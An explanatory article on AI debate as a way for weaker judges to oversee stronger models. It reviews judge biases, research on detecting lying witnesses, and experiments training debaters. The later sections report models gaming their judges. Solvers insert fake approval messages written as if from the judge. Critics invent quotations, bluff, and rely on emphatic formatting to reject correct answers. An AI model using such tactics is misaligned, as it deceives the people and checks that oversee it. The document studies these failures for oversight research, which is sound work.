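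Besides changing the tone, an invented citation adds false evidence, which gives a judge who believes it a reason to change the verdict. In a debate, the opponent could object that the study does not exist. The jargon in Liu and colleagues' debates is a purer test of authoritative tone because it added no facts. Its 7-point effect on people was not statistically significant.

Human and model judges both seem to favor the side that says more, but neither Liu and colleagues' verbosity test nor Khan and colleagues' trial of different word limits isolates the effect of length.

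### Swapping the order

Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest of these tests because it leaves their content and style unchanged. When Yin and colleagues did this, the three models changed their verdict in 13% to 20% of cases. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used harder comparisons, between answers of similar quality written by the same model. Even the most consistent judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of cases. People were inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. Feng and colleagues allowed ties, so some of these inconsistencies involved a preference in one order and a tie in the other.

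A judge's verdict can change with the order of the parties even when the judge has no overall preference for either position. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 set-ups of various models judge legal disputes, then repeated some of the cases with the parties in the opposite order. Between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the set-up. Eight set-ups significantly favoured one position, three the first and five the second. The other 12 had no clear preference, but some of their verdicts still changed. GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, changed 58% of its verdicts while choosing the first party almost exactly half the time.

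Unstable verdicts limit accuracy even when a judge has no preferred position. If a judge's verdict depends on the order in 15% of debates, and the order is random, the judge will be right in only half of those, so its accuracy can be at most 92.5%.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by which advocate had written the arguments. But when Suttle and Lillis showed it an argument for only one side, it abandoned its original verdict in 82% of cases. Despite seeming to resist persuasion, it probably wasn't weighing the arguments carefully. In the lens model, a judge can have low cue use because it ignores style or because its verdicts are mostly noise, and only the first kind of judge is useful.

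### Legal points and the way advocates make them

Suttle and Lillis's main experiment was effectively a debate. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the original judges. Four models of varying skill acted as advocates. Each judge in the experiment read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Because every advocate argued for both parties in every case, a judge who went only by the merits of the cases would have picked each advocate half the time.

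The stronger advocates won 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the better advocate won between 63% and more than 90%. These disputes have no agreed right answer, so the results show how much an advocate's skill influences the judges, but not whether it leads them to wrong decisions.

Skill could mean finding better legal points or presenting the same points more convincingly. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis gave advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If weaker advocates lost because they missed good points, the summary should have closed the gap between them and stronger advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a significant amount.

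Two of the advocates also each argued against a copy of itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, winning between 51% and 68% of the time. GPT-4o, the weaker of the two, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did. Good legal points therefore helped, but they explained only a small part of the stronger advocates' advantage.

The rest may reflect more than empty style. An advocate with the same list of points can still choose the best of them, connect them to the facts and reason more clearly, and a good judge should reward all of that. Liu and colleagues tried to rewrite arguments without changing their reasoning. Suttle and Lillis did not, so their experiment cannot separate eloquence from sound argument.

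The number of arguments also affected decisions, but the direction varied by judge. The four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano with more reasoning tended to pick the advocate who made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to pick the one who made fewer. A debater would need to know which model was judging to exploit this cue.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the model judges did. The models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The models may have been responding to something the graduates did not value, but the graduates agreed with each other too little to be a strong standard for comparison.

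## Confidence, detail, tone and concessions in studies of witnesses and liars

For decades, psychologists have asked some people to lie or tell the truth and others to judge which they did. The experimenters know who lied, so they can measure both how well a cue indicates lying and how much it influences observers. Their samples are also far larger than those in debate research. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages.

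The judges in these studies had no special training or aids, and half of the studies used messages shorter than about a minute. Bond and DePaulo found that the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. No group averaged more than 73%. Hartwig and Bond note that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

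A debate judge hears two opposing speakers and must reject one, so a general readiness to believe people favours neither side. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′, a measure of judges' sensitivity that is unaffected by this readiness. It averaged 0.24, meaning that truths seemed more honest than lies by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If impressions follow a normal distribution, a judge who compares a liar with a truth teller and picks the one who seems more honest will be right about 57% of the time (Φ(0.24/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). Michael and colleagues' judges did much better than this, so most of their accuracy probably came from something other than such impressions.

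### Weak cues or wrong ones

People might be poor at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the right signs are faint. *Cues to Deception* (Bella DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) measured how strong the signs are in a meta-analysis of 120 studies and 158 possible cues. Researchers usually report a cue's strength as a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between the averages for liars and truth tellers divided by the spread within each group. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median d of 0.10 across 88 of these cues, so liars' and truth tellers' scores on a typical cue overlap by 96%. A judge who used one such cue to compare a liar with a truth teller would pick the right person about 53% of the time.

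Hartwig and Bond compare DePaulo and colleagues' results with their own figures for what makes people suspect a lie. The table lists the cues most similar to those in debates. Its last column converts each cue's correlation with lying into the chance that a judge using only that cue, in the right direction, would pick the truth teller from a pair. The conversion assumes that each cue is normally distributed.

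| Speaker's behaviour | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar | Chance of picking the truth teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more details | −.20 | −.37 | 61% |
| Talks for longer | −.04 | −.12 | 52% |
| Sounds uncertain | .14 | .43 | 58% |
| Seems competent | −.02 | −.59 | 51% |
| Seems plausible | −.11 | −.47 | 56% |
| Seems cooperative | −.32 | −.41 | 68% |
| Seems friendly | −.18 | −.35 | 60% |
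| Has a pleasant voice | −.04 | −.31 | 52% |

Judges read all of these cues in the right direction. Across the 57 cues for which Hartwig and Bond had enough data, how strongly a cue was related to lying correlated at .59 with how strongly it was related to judgments of lying. The correlation rose to .72 when they included only studies that had measured both in the same speakers. The two relationships differed significantly for 22 cues, all of which were more strongly related to judgments than to lying. Hartwig and Bond found no case in which people mistook a real sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

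Some cues still affect judgments far more than they should. Seeming competent had the strongest link to being believed but almost no link to telling the truth, although the link to truth-telling was measured in only 90 speakers. Truth tellers gave clearly more details than liars but hardly spoke for longer, so a judge who favours the longer speech as a sign of detail loses most of the information that detail provides about who is telling the truth.

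Hartwig and Bond then used the lens model to work out how much each source of error matters. The correlation between judgments and the truth was .21, which they broke down as

.21 = .93 × .36 × .63

The factors are, in order, how well the judges weighted the cues, how well the cues predicted the truth, and how consistent the judges were. Perfect weighting would raise accuracy only from .21 to about .23. Perfect weighting and perfect consistency together would raise it to .36, the highest accuracy possible with these cues. In studies of other kinds of judgment, the cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of .80, and people's accuracy was .56.

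Hartwig and Bond could not measure the .93 directly. They calculated it by dividing .21 by the other two numbers, assuming that the judges had no valid information beyond the measured cues. If the judges had as much extra information as people have in other kinds of judgment, the figure would be between .73 and .86. Teaching judges to weigh the cues better would then help more, but the weakness of the cues would still be the main limit.

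Even these modest validity figures may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke simulated how researchers run and publish deception studies, and concluded that many reported effects may be greatly inflated. Small samples and selective publication are enough to cause this. With 20 liars and 20 truth tellers, a difference must reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published effect from studies of that size would be at least that large, even if the true difference were 0.10. The figure for cooperativeness, apparently the best cue in the table, comes from only three studies with 222 speakers in total.

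### How debaters differ from witnesses

Debate judges usually read text, so they cannot hear a voice or see a face. This may not reduce their accuracy much. In the experiments Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who read a transcript told lies from truths about as well as people who heard the speaker or watched a video with sound. People who watched silent video did worse. The useful signs therefore seem to be mostly in the words, which a debate transcript keeps. However, some figures in the table, such as those for sounding uncertain, depend partly on delivery and may not apply to hedged writing.

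Witnesses also mostly speak without an opponent who knows the facts and can point out a false detail or challenge an evasive answer. Talking to the speaker does not make up for this, since people who judged someone they were talking to did not do significantly better than people who only watched.

Debaters have time to prepare, and Bond and DePaulo found that planned lies were slightly harder to detect than unplanned ones (d = −0.14). Judges in their study were right 55.9% of the time when they had already seen the speaker and 52.3% when they had not. A judge who meets the same debater many times might gain a similar small advantage.

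The most important difference between witnesses and debaters is where their details come from. A truthful witness can describe something that happened, while a liar has to invent much of the account. In a hidden-story debate, both sides have read the same story, so the dishonest debater can fill a speech with real names, times and places and lie only about what they mean. Detail may therefore be a weaker sign of honesty in debaters than in witnesses.

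A language model can also adapt to its judge more thoroughly than a witness can. A human liar usually tells the story once to a stranger, while Khan and colleagues' debaters kept only the most persuasive of many drafts. That much selection could remove a habit that gives away an inexperienced human liar.

### Judging by detail alone

If most cues are nearly useless, a judge might do better by ignoring all but the best one. Verschuere and colleagues tested this idea in nine studies. In the first, 39 students read handwritten alibis. About half judged whether each writer was lying, using any cues they liked. The others rated only how verifiable each statement was, without knowing that the study was about lying. Those looking for lies rated true and false alibis almost the same (d = 0.10), while those rating verifiability gave true alibis higher scores (d = 0.89).

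Two larger studies with 338 participants added a group who rated only how detailed each statement was. On a scale from −100 to 100, people looking for lies gave true statements an average of 27 and false ones 25. People rating detail gave true statements 37 and false ones 15. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each of the 64 statements and classified statements above a cut-off as true. They chose the cut-off in one study and tested it in the other.

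| What participants rated | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Whether the writer was lying, using any cue | 50–52% |
| Detail alone | 65–67% |
| Verifiability alone | 69–70% |

These results average many people's ratings, which removes much of the error in individual ratings. The d values of around 1 in these studies are also not comparable with DePaulo and colleagues', because these d values measure how consistently each person's average rating was higher for truths than for lies, rather than how far apart individual statements were.

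Verschuere and colleagues also tried the method in live interviews, where four interviewers spoke to 44 people and rated the detail in their accounts from 0 to 10. The interviewers treated any account scoring 6 or more as true, and correctly classified 91% of truths and 67% of lies, or 79% overall. With so few interviewees, the true overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 89%, and there was no comparison group of interviewers working without the rule. Relying on one cue also works only if the cue is a good one, since participants in another study who rated how much a speaker looked away, instead of how much detail the speaker gave, hardly separated truths from lies.

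The last two studies compared detail alone with a set of four cues: detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of not remembering. Some participants in the detail-only groups also received an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people.

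| Instructions | Verschuere and colleagues | Zickfeld and Elbæk |
|---|---|---|
| Four cues | 54.3% and 59.1% | 64.2% |
| Detail alone, no explicit rule | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Detail alone, explicit rule | 66.4% | 67.0% |

In the replication, the benefit of using only one cue mostly disappeared. Without an explicit rule, judging by detail alone was slightly less accurate than using four cues. With the rule, it was 2.8 points more accurate, compared with 7.3 points in the original study. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but their data were only 1.23 times as likely if the two methods differed as if they did not. There is stronger evidence that people can classify about two thirds of these statements correctly when they attend to specific features.

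Telling people to look for detail can also make them worse at spotting liars. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), native Arabic speakers judged either a truthful or a lying interviewee. Only 23% of those told to look for detail recognised the liar, compared with 43% of those without the instruction. The instruction made observers find the interviewees more believable. A liar who gives a moderate amount of detail can seem truthful if the observer has no fixed standard for how much detail to expect and nobody to compare the liar with.

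A debate judge can compare the two debaters with each other, and a character limit gives them equal space, so the judge doesn't have to choose a cut-off for how much detail is enough. But a dishonest debater can still copy details from the story, so the judges in Parrish and colleagues' pilot who preferred the more detailed answers may have gained little from doing so.

### Details that someone could check

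Detail helps a liar sound convincing, but any detail that someone can check may expose the lie. The verifiability approach, a lie detection method based on this dilemma, counts only details an investigator could check, such as a card payment, a phone call or the name of a companion. In *Exploiting liars' verbal strategies by examining the verifiability of details*, 38 people wrote true or false accounts of what they had been doing for half an hour. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers and just as many uncheckable ones.

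*The verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis by Palena and colleagues, combined 20 comparisons involving 1,532 people. Truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, with a standardised difference of 0.42. Given one truth teller and one liar, a judge who picked the speaker with more checkable details would be right about 62% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for details of every kind. Uncheckable details did not reliably separate the two groups.

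Unlike most approaches, looking for checkable details can still work when liars know about it. A liar who hears that judges like eye contact, for example, can simply make eye contact. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) had 44 people commit a mock crime and lie about it in writing, while 43 innocent people wrote truthful statements. They warned half of each group that someone would check how verifiable their statements were. Among those warned, truth tellers gave far more checkable details than liars (d = 1.14).

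Truth tellers can respond to the warning by mentioning a receipt or a witness, but a liar who does the same risks exposure. The warning therefore works like the education requirement in Spence's hiring model, because the standard is harder for liars to meet. In Palena and colleagues' meta-analysis, the size of the difference between truth tellers and liars depended on whether speakers had received such a warning.

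But the original result was probably inflated. *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, a direct replication with 72 people, found a difference of only 0.50 after the same warning, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.98. In that experiment, counting all details separated liars from truth tellers better (0.80) than counting only the checkable ones. The approach also failed in *The Lies we Live*, where people lied or told the truth about their occupation. Across experiments, the difference tends to be smaller when speakers have an incentive to appear credible, as debaters always do.

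A hidden-story debate includes a similar warning, because the opponent can look up any detail. A dishonest debater who expects this may become vague, as some did in OpenAI's debates about physics, or may stick to accurate details that prove nothing. The risk of exposure also deters only liars who care about it, and a language model may invent checkable details anyway.

### Confident witnesses

Sounding uncertain is a weak sign of lying (.14), but observers respond to it strongly (.43). An honest witness can also be wrong, and confidence might then indicate how good the witness's memory is. John Wixted and Gary Wells examined whether it does in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), a review of research on police lineups.

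They concluded that confidence is a good guide to accuracy when police test a witness's memory properly. In a proper test, the suspect does not stand out from the others in the lineup, the officer in charge does not influence the choice, and the witness states a level of confidence immediately. Under these conditions, adults who are highly confident when they identify a suspect are usually right, and those with low confidence are much more likely to be wrong. When the lineup is unfair, even a highly confident identification may be wrong. Confidence that a witness expresses months later in court is a poor guide, because other people's comments and repeated questioning can increase it without improving the memory.

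A debater's confidence meets almost none of these conditions. Debaters are assigned a side and choose their words to win. Their confidence can also grow during the debate for reasons unrelated to the truth, as it did in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment. A closer equivalent to a good lineup would be to ask a model for its confidence in an answer before assigning it a side or showing it an opponent's case.

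Mock jurors tend to trust confident witnesses. In *Juror Decision Making in Eyewitness Identification Cases* (1988), Cutler, Penrod and Stuve showed participants versions of a trial that differed in how sure the witness was and in several conditions that affect memory, such as whether the robber wore a disguise. The witness's confidence influenced the verdicts, but those conditions had little effect. Confidence can be informative, but the participants neglected the circumstances that determine whether it is.

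Confidence can hurt a witness who turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues ran two experiments in which mock jurors learned that a witness had made an error. The error damaged the witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken point. Jurors who knew about the error could find a less confident witness more credible than a more confident one. The researchers think the jurors were judging calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

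A debate judge can therefore check whether each debater's confidence matched their accuracy, rather than favour the surer speaker. If a debater hesitated only over the point that proved false, the judge has reason to trust their firmer claims. When a debater was certain about everything and wrong about something, their certainty is little evidence that their other claims are true.

The method depends on someone exposing the error, so a confident debater keeps the advantage if the opponent misses it. It can also favour the wrong side, as in the "Jupiter's Joke" debate, where the judge lost trust in the honest debater over one flatly stated mistake. Tenney and colleagues' results suggest that the judge would have lost less trust if the debater had hedged. But model judges such as those in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment might have marked the debater down for hedging before anyone found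 a mistake.

### Pleasant and cooperative speakers

Observers tend to believe friendly, cooperative people, and in Hartwig and Bond's figures truth tellers seemed somewhat friendlier and more cooperative than liars. These are overall impressions, which can depend as much on what a person says as on their tone. Someone who politely refuses to discuss a topic will still seem uncooperative. Observers took such refusals as a sign of lying (.37), and liars were slightly more likely to make them (.10).

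Smiling and nodding had almost no relation to lying or to being judged a liar. People with a pleasant face (−.44) or a pleasant voice (−.31) were much more likely to be believed, but liars and truth tellers hardly differed on either. Judges may therefore be right to consider whether a speaker answers questions, but wrong to favor a pleasant manner.

In written debates, this means judging whether a debater answered a question separately from how politely they responded. A debater can thank the judge for an excellent question and then avoid it. In the debate about Pashkov's arms sale, the honest debater was irritated but answered fully.

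Negative remarks are just as uninformative. Liars made slightly more of them (.10), and observers gave them almost no weight (.05). Speakers who behaved oddly were more likely to be judged liars (a correlation of .29), but Hartwig and Bond had no figure for whether liars behave more oddly. A judge who dislikes a debater's emojis may be reacting in a similar way.

### Admitting a weak point

A witness who admits to having forgotten something, corrects an earlier statement, or mentions a fact that looks bad might resemble a debater who concedes a point. DePaulo and colleagues concluded that liars' stories contain fewer ordinary imperfections, such as spontaneous corrections and admissions of not remembering, than true stories do. People telling the truth may feel less need to make their account seem perfect.

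Liars, however, are more likely to give reasons why they can't provide information, such as that it was dark or that the events happened long ago. So "I don't remember the colour of the car" may be a slight sign of honesty, while "it was too dark to see the colour of the car" may be a slight sign of lying. A judge who rewarded every admission would be combining cues that partly cancel out.

Honest speakers do not clearly make more unflattering admissions than liars, either. In Hartwig and Bond's table, liars gave slightly more self-deprecating details than truth tellers (.07) and were somewhat more likely to admit responsibility (.16). These figures come from only 64 and 123 speakers, respectively, so even their direction is uncertain. Observers gave neither kind of admission much weight.

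In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested whether it helps one side in a trial to reveal a weakness before the other side does, a tactic they called stealing thunder. In one experiment, students acted as jurors in a criminal case with a damaging fact about the defendant. Some never learned the fact, some learned it from the prosecutor, and some heard it first from the defence lawyer and then from the prosecutor. The fact did less harm when the defence revealed it first. The same happened in a civil trial, and the researchers' analysis suggested that early disclosure worked by making the side that revealed the weakness more credible.

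Revealing a weakness in its own case helps a debater if the opponent would have revealed it anyway, which will often be true when the opponent has read the whole story. If the opponent would have missed the weakness, the debater may lose more from revealing it than it gains in credibility.

The effect of a concession can also depend on whether the speaker answers it. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (Daniel O'Keefe, 1999) combined experiments comparing one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing ones. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answered the opposing arguments, but less persuasive and no more credible if they didn't. These differences were small. In advertisements, admitting a drawback without answering it made the message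 more credible but not more persuasive.

This evidence suggests that a debater who concedes a point should also rebut it, for example by saying "My opponent is right that a patrol was near, though it had already passed". This is good practice for an honest debater too, because the judge learns which facts both sides accept and why they don't settle the question. But the rebuttal persuades only if the judge believes it, and the judge may be unable to check whether the patrol had passed.

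Williams and colleagues and O'Keefe studied how people respond to speakers who disclose weaknesses, but did not measure whether those speakers are more often right. A lawyer with a guilty client can reveal a past conviction as easily as a lawyer with an innocent one, and a dishonest debater can grant a harmless point to earn trust for a false one. Small concessions are therefore a much less reliable sign of who is right than the complete surrenders in Khan and colleagues' study.

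## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

When developers train a debater with reinforcement learning, the model writes speeches, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes speeches like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns to use the cues the judge favours without being told what they are. If bold text wins slightly more often than plain text, the model uses more of it, whether or not the side it is arguing for is right.

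Instead of training their debaters, Khan and colleagues had them choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts, which has a similar effect. Suppose one draft in ten contains a certain cue and the judge always prefers drafts that have it. The chosen draft will then contain the cue about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the cue identified honest debaters only because dishonest ones seldom used it, this selection would make it nearly useless.

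Training debaters to win can also help the judge. If the judge mostly rewards relevant evidence, debaters should get better at finding it, and the honest side usually has more of it to find.

### Early results with hidden stories

In Khan and colleagues' study, selecting speeches for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if every answer it rejects is wrong. Arnesen and colleagues also think it is unclear whether judges in debates kept getting more accurate as skill increased among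 the strongest debaters.

Models trained on human feedback can mislead people in a similar way, and they too have no opponent arguing against their answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that this training can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes an early attempt to train debaters. Two copies of a Claude 2 model each independently wrote one statement about a story the judge could not see. The judge, also based on Claude 2, had instructions to trust only verified quotes. Radhakrishnan set no limit on quoting but planned to add one if the debaters started copying out the story. They never did, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant even as later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. The judge therefore probably did not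 reward quoting more, or at least not strongly enough for the debaters to learn to do it.

Radhakrishnan read about 30 of the debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the debaters were learning to choose better evidence. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Training the judge on correct answers raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%, even after the same training.

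Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue in two-round debates. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and training favoured the one that made the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had tuned on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. After training, the model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained model debated than when two copies of the starting version did.

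Training also changed the debaters' style. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version. Consultants trained in a similar way quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the speeches. Across versions of the debater, its win rates had a correlation of .98 with the original judge's, compared with .51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned habits that worked mainly on their own judge, while the debaters' habits were more general, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

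Both copies of the debater learned to quote more, so counting quotes would not help the judge choose between them, just as in Khan and colleagues' tournament. Confident wording did not help either. In one debate, two copies of the final model argued about why a family in a story was travelling through space. One claimed that the story "explicitly stated" a missionary purpose, and the other that it "explicitly stated" a financial one. The first cited a line about having babies and the second a line about an old man's fortune, but neither line stated the family's purpose.

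Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. These figures are averages over versions from different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |
| Consultants for both answers, side by side | 75% |
| Consultants for both answers, separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
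| One consultant | 68% |

Most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing the case for both answers. Rebuttals seemed to add little, since the judge was just as accurate on one-round debates, where neither side could respond to the other.

### A solver and a critic

In those experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let one debater choose its own. This debater, the solver, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. A critic then comments on it, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout. The team knew the correct answers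 but used them only to measure the results.

The judge evaluates each solution eight times independently. If it accepts the solution six times, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore gains from every rejection, even of a correct solution. If the solver is right three quarters of the time, a critic that always objects is the dishonest debater in three quarters of debates.

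To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When most solutions are correct, it shows a decline in the judge's performance more clearly than accuracy does. For example, a judge who reads 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, and misjudges five in each group, is 90% accurate, with a correlation of .73. If the judge later accepts every correct solution but also 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy drops only to 80%, but the correlation drops to .40.

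For comparison, the team trained a solver whose judge read the solution without a critique. This solver's scores kept rising during training, but the correlation fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading only the solution | 72.6% | Declined |
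| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. It considers the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples improved the solver.

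Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments approving its own work, written as if by the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

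In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch, which gave 128 orders. It then wrote a long passage of imagined approval from the judge and the critic, and the judge accepted the answer. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

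Training against a critic largely prevented these habits. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but late in training it no longer used the other tricks.

Another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggests why such tricks spread so easily. They trained solvers on only a fifth of the problems. The solver that learned from correct answers did far better on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller for the solver that learned from the judge's verdicts. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge may work on any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. The same would apply to a forceful tone, which a debater can use in any argument.

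### What the critic learned

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary trials without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's verbosity bias. The solver's accuracy collapsed in these trials, according to the team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, but did not limit its private reasoning.

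Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, so an objection was some evidence that the solution was wrong. By the end, it objected to nearly every solution, so the judge could learn something only from the content of an objection.

The critic's instructions made no difference to this outcome. The usual instructions were to serve the truth and confirm correct solutions, while another version was to make the strongest possible case against the solver. Critics trained under either version learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. They also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as asking whether a number should be real or complex. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

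Two of the published debates show that the critic could be just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In both, it announced a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. In the first debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and used a boundary value that the variables could never reach. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge rejected the solution. In the second, the solver had correctly found the values of x that made three terms a geometric sequence. The critic declared the solution wrong, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted it.

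With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes won too often. The post describes critics that wrote in capitals, demanded a rejection and called flaws irrefutable. The solver's accuracy still held up.

The team is willing to accept a critic that lies because, after training, they keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. But Kenton and colleagues do not consider the problem solved, because a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. They also think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the debaters.

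### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and added bold text and capitals for emphasis. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes.

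When the solver could add a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts became more accurate and focused more on the mathematics, even though the solver also turned to bold text, capitals and accusations. With the rebuttal, solvers trained on the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained on the ordinary judge with only a critique. The rebuttal may have helped because emphasis on both sides cancelled out, but it also gave the solver a chance to correct false claims. Preliminary trials with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

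The team also instructed some debaters to mislead the judge. Solvers told to give wrong answers did so at first, and one wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. They later learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Critics with similar instructions kept inventing errors in front of the weakened judge, because it believed them. With these critics, the solver became about as accurate as with ordinary ones, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

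The model's ability to recognise errors did not make it good at persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded one critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The first learned well, so the model could recognise many errors, but the second improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely.

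### Critics who win with spurious objections

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their judge fared worse. They trained the model Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on easier math problems, with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack nearly all of them in harsh, emphatic language, often by insisting that a solution was not a complete proof. As a result, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

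In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A judge who took the initial agreement as a sign of fairness might have trusted the attack more. A stronger judge slowed this decline but did not prevent it.

Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because the solver learns to be right as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average, so the solver keeps learning to be right. This might satisfy a developer who wants only a better solver, but someone who reads the debate to find out whether a solution is correct would usually be misled when it is.

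Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes partly from the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team restricted the length of the model's reasoning. The DeepMind model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

### Choosing the best of many critiques

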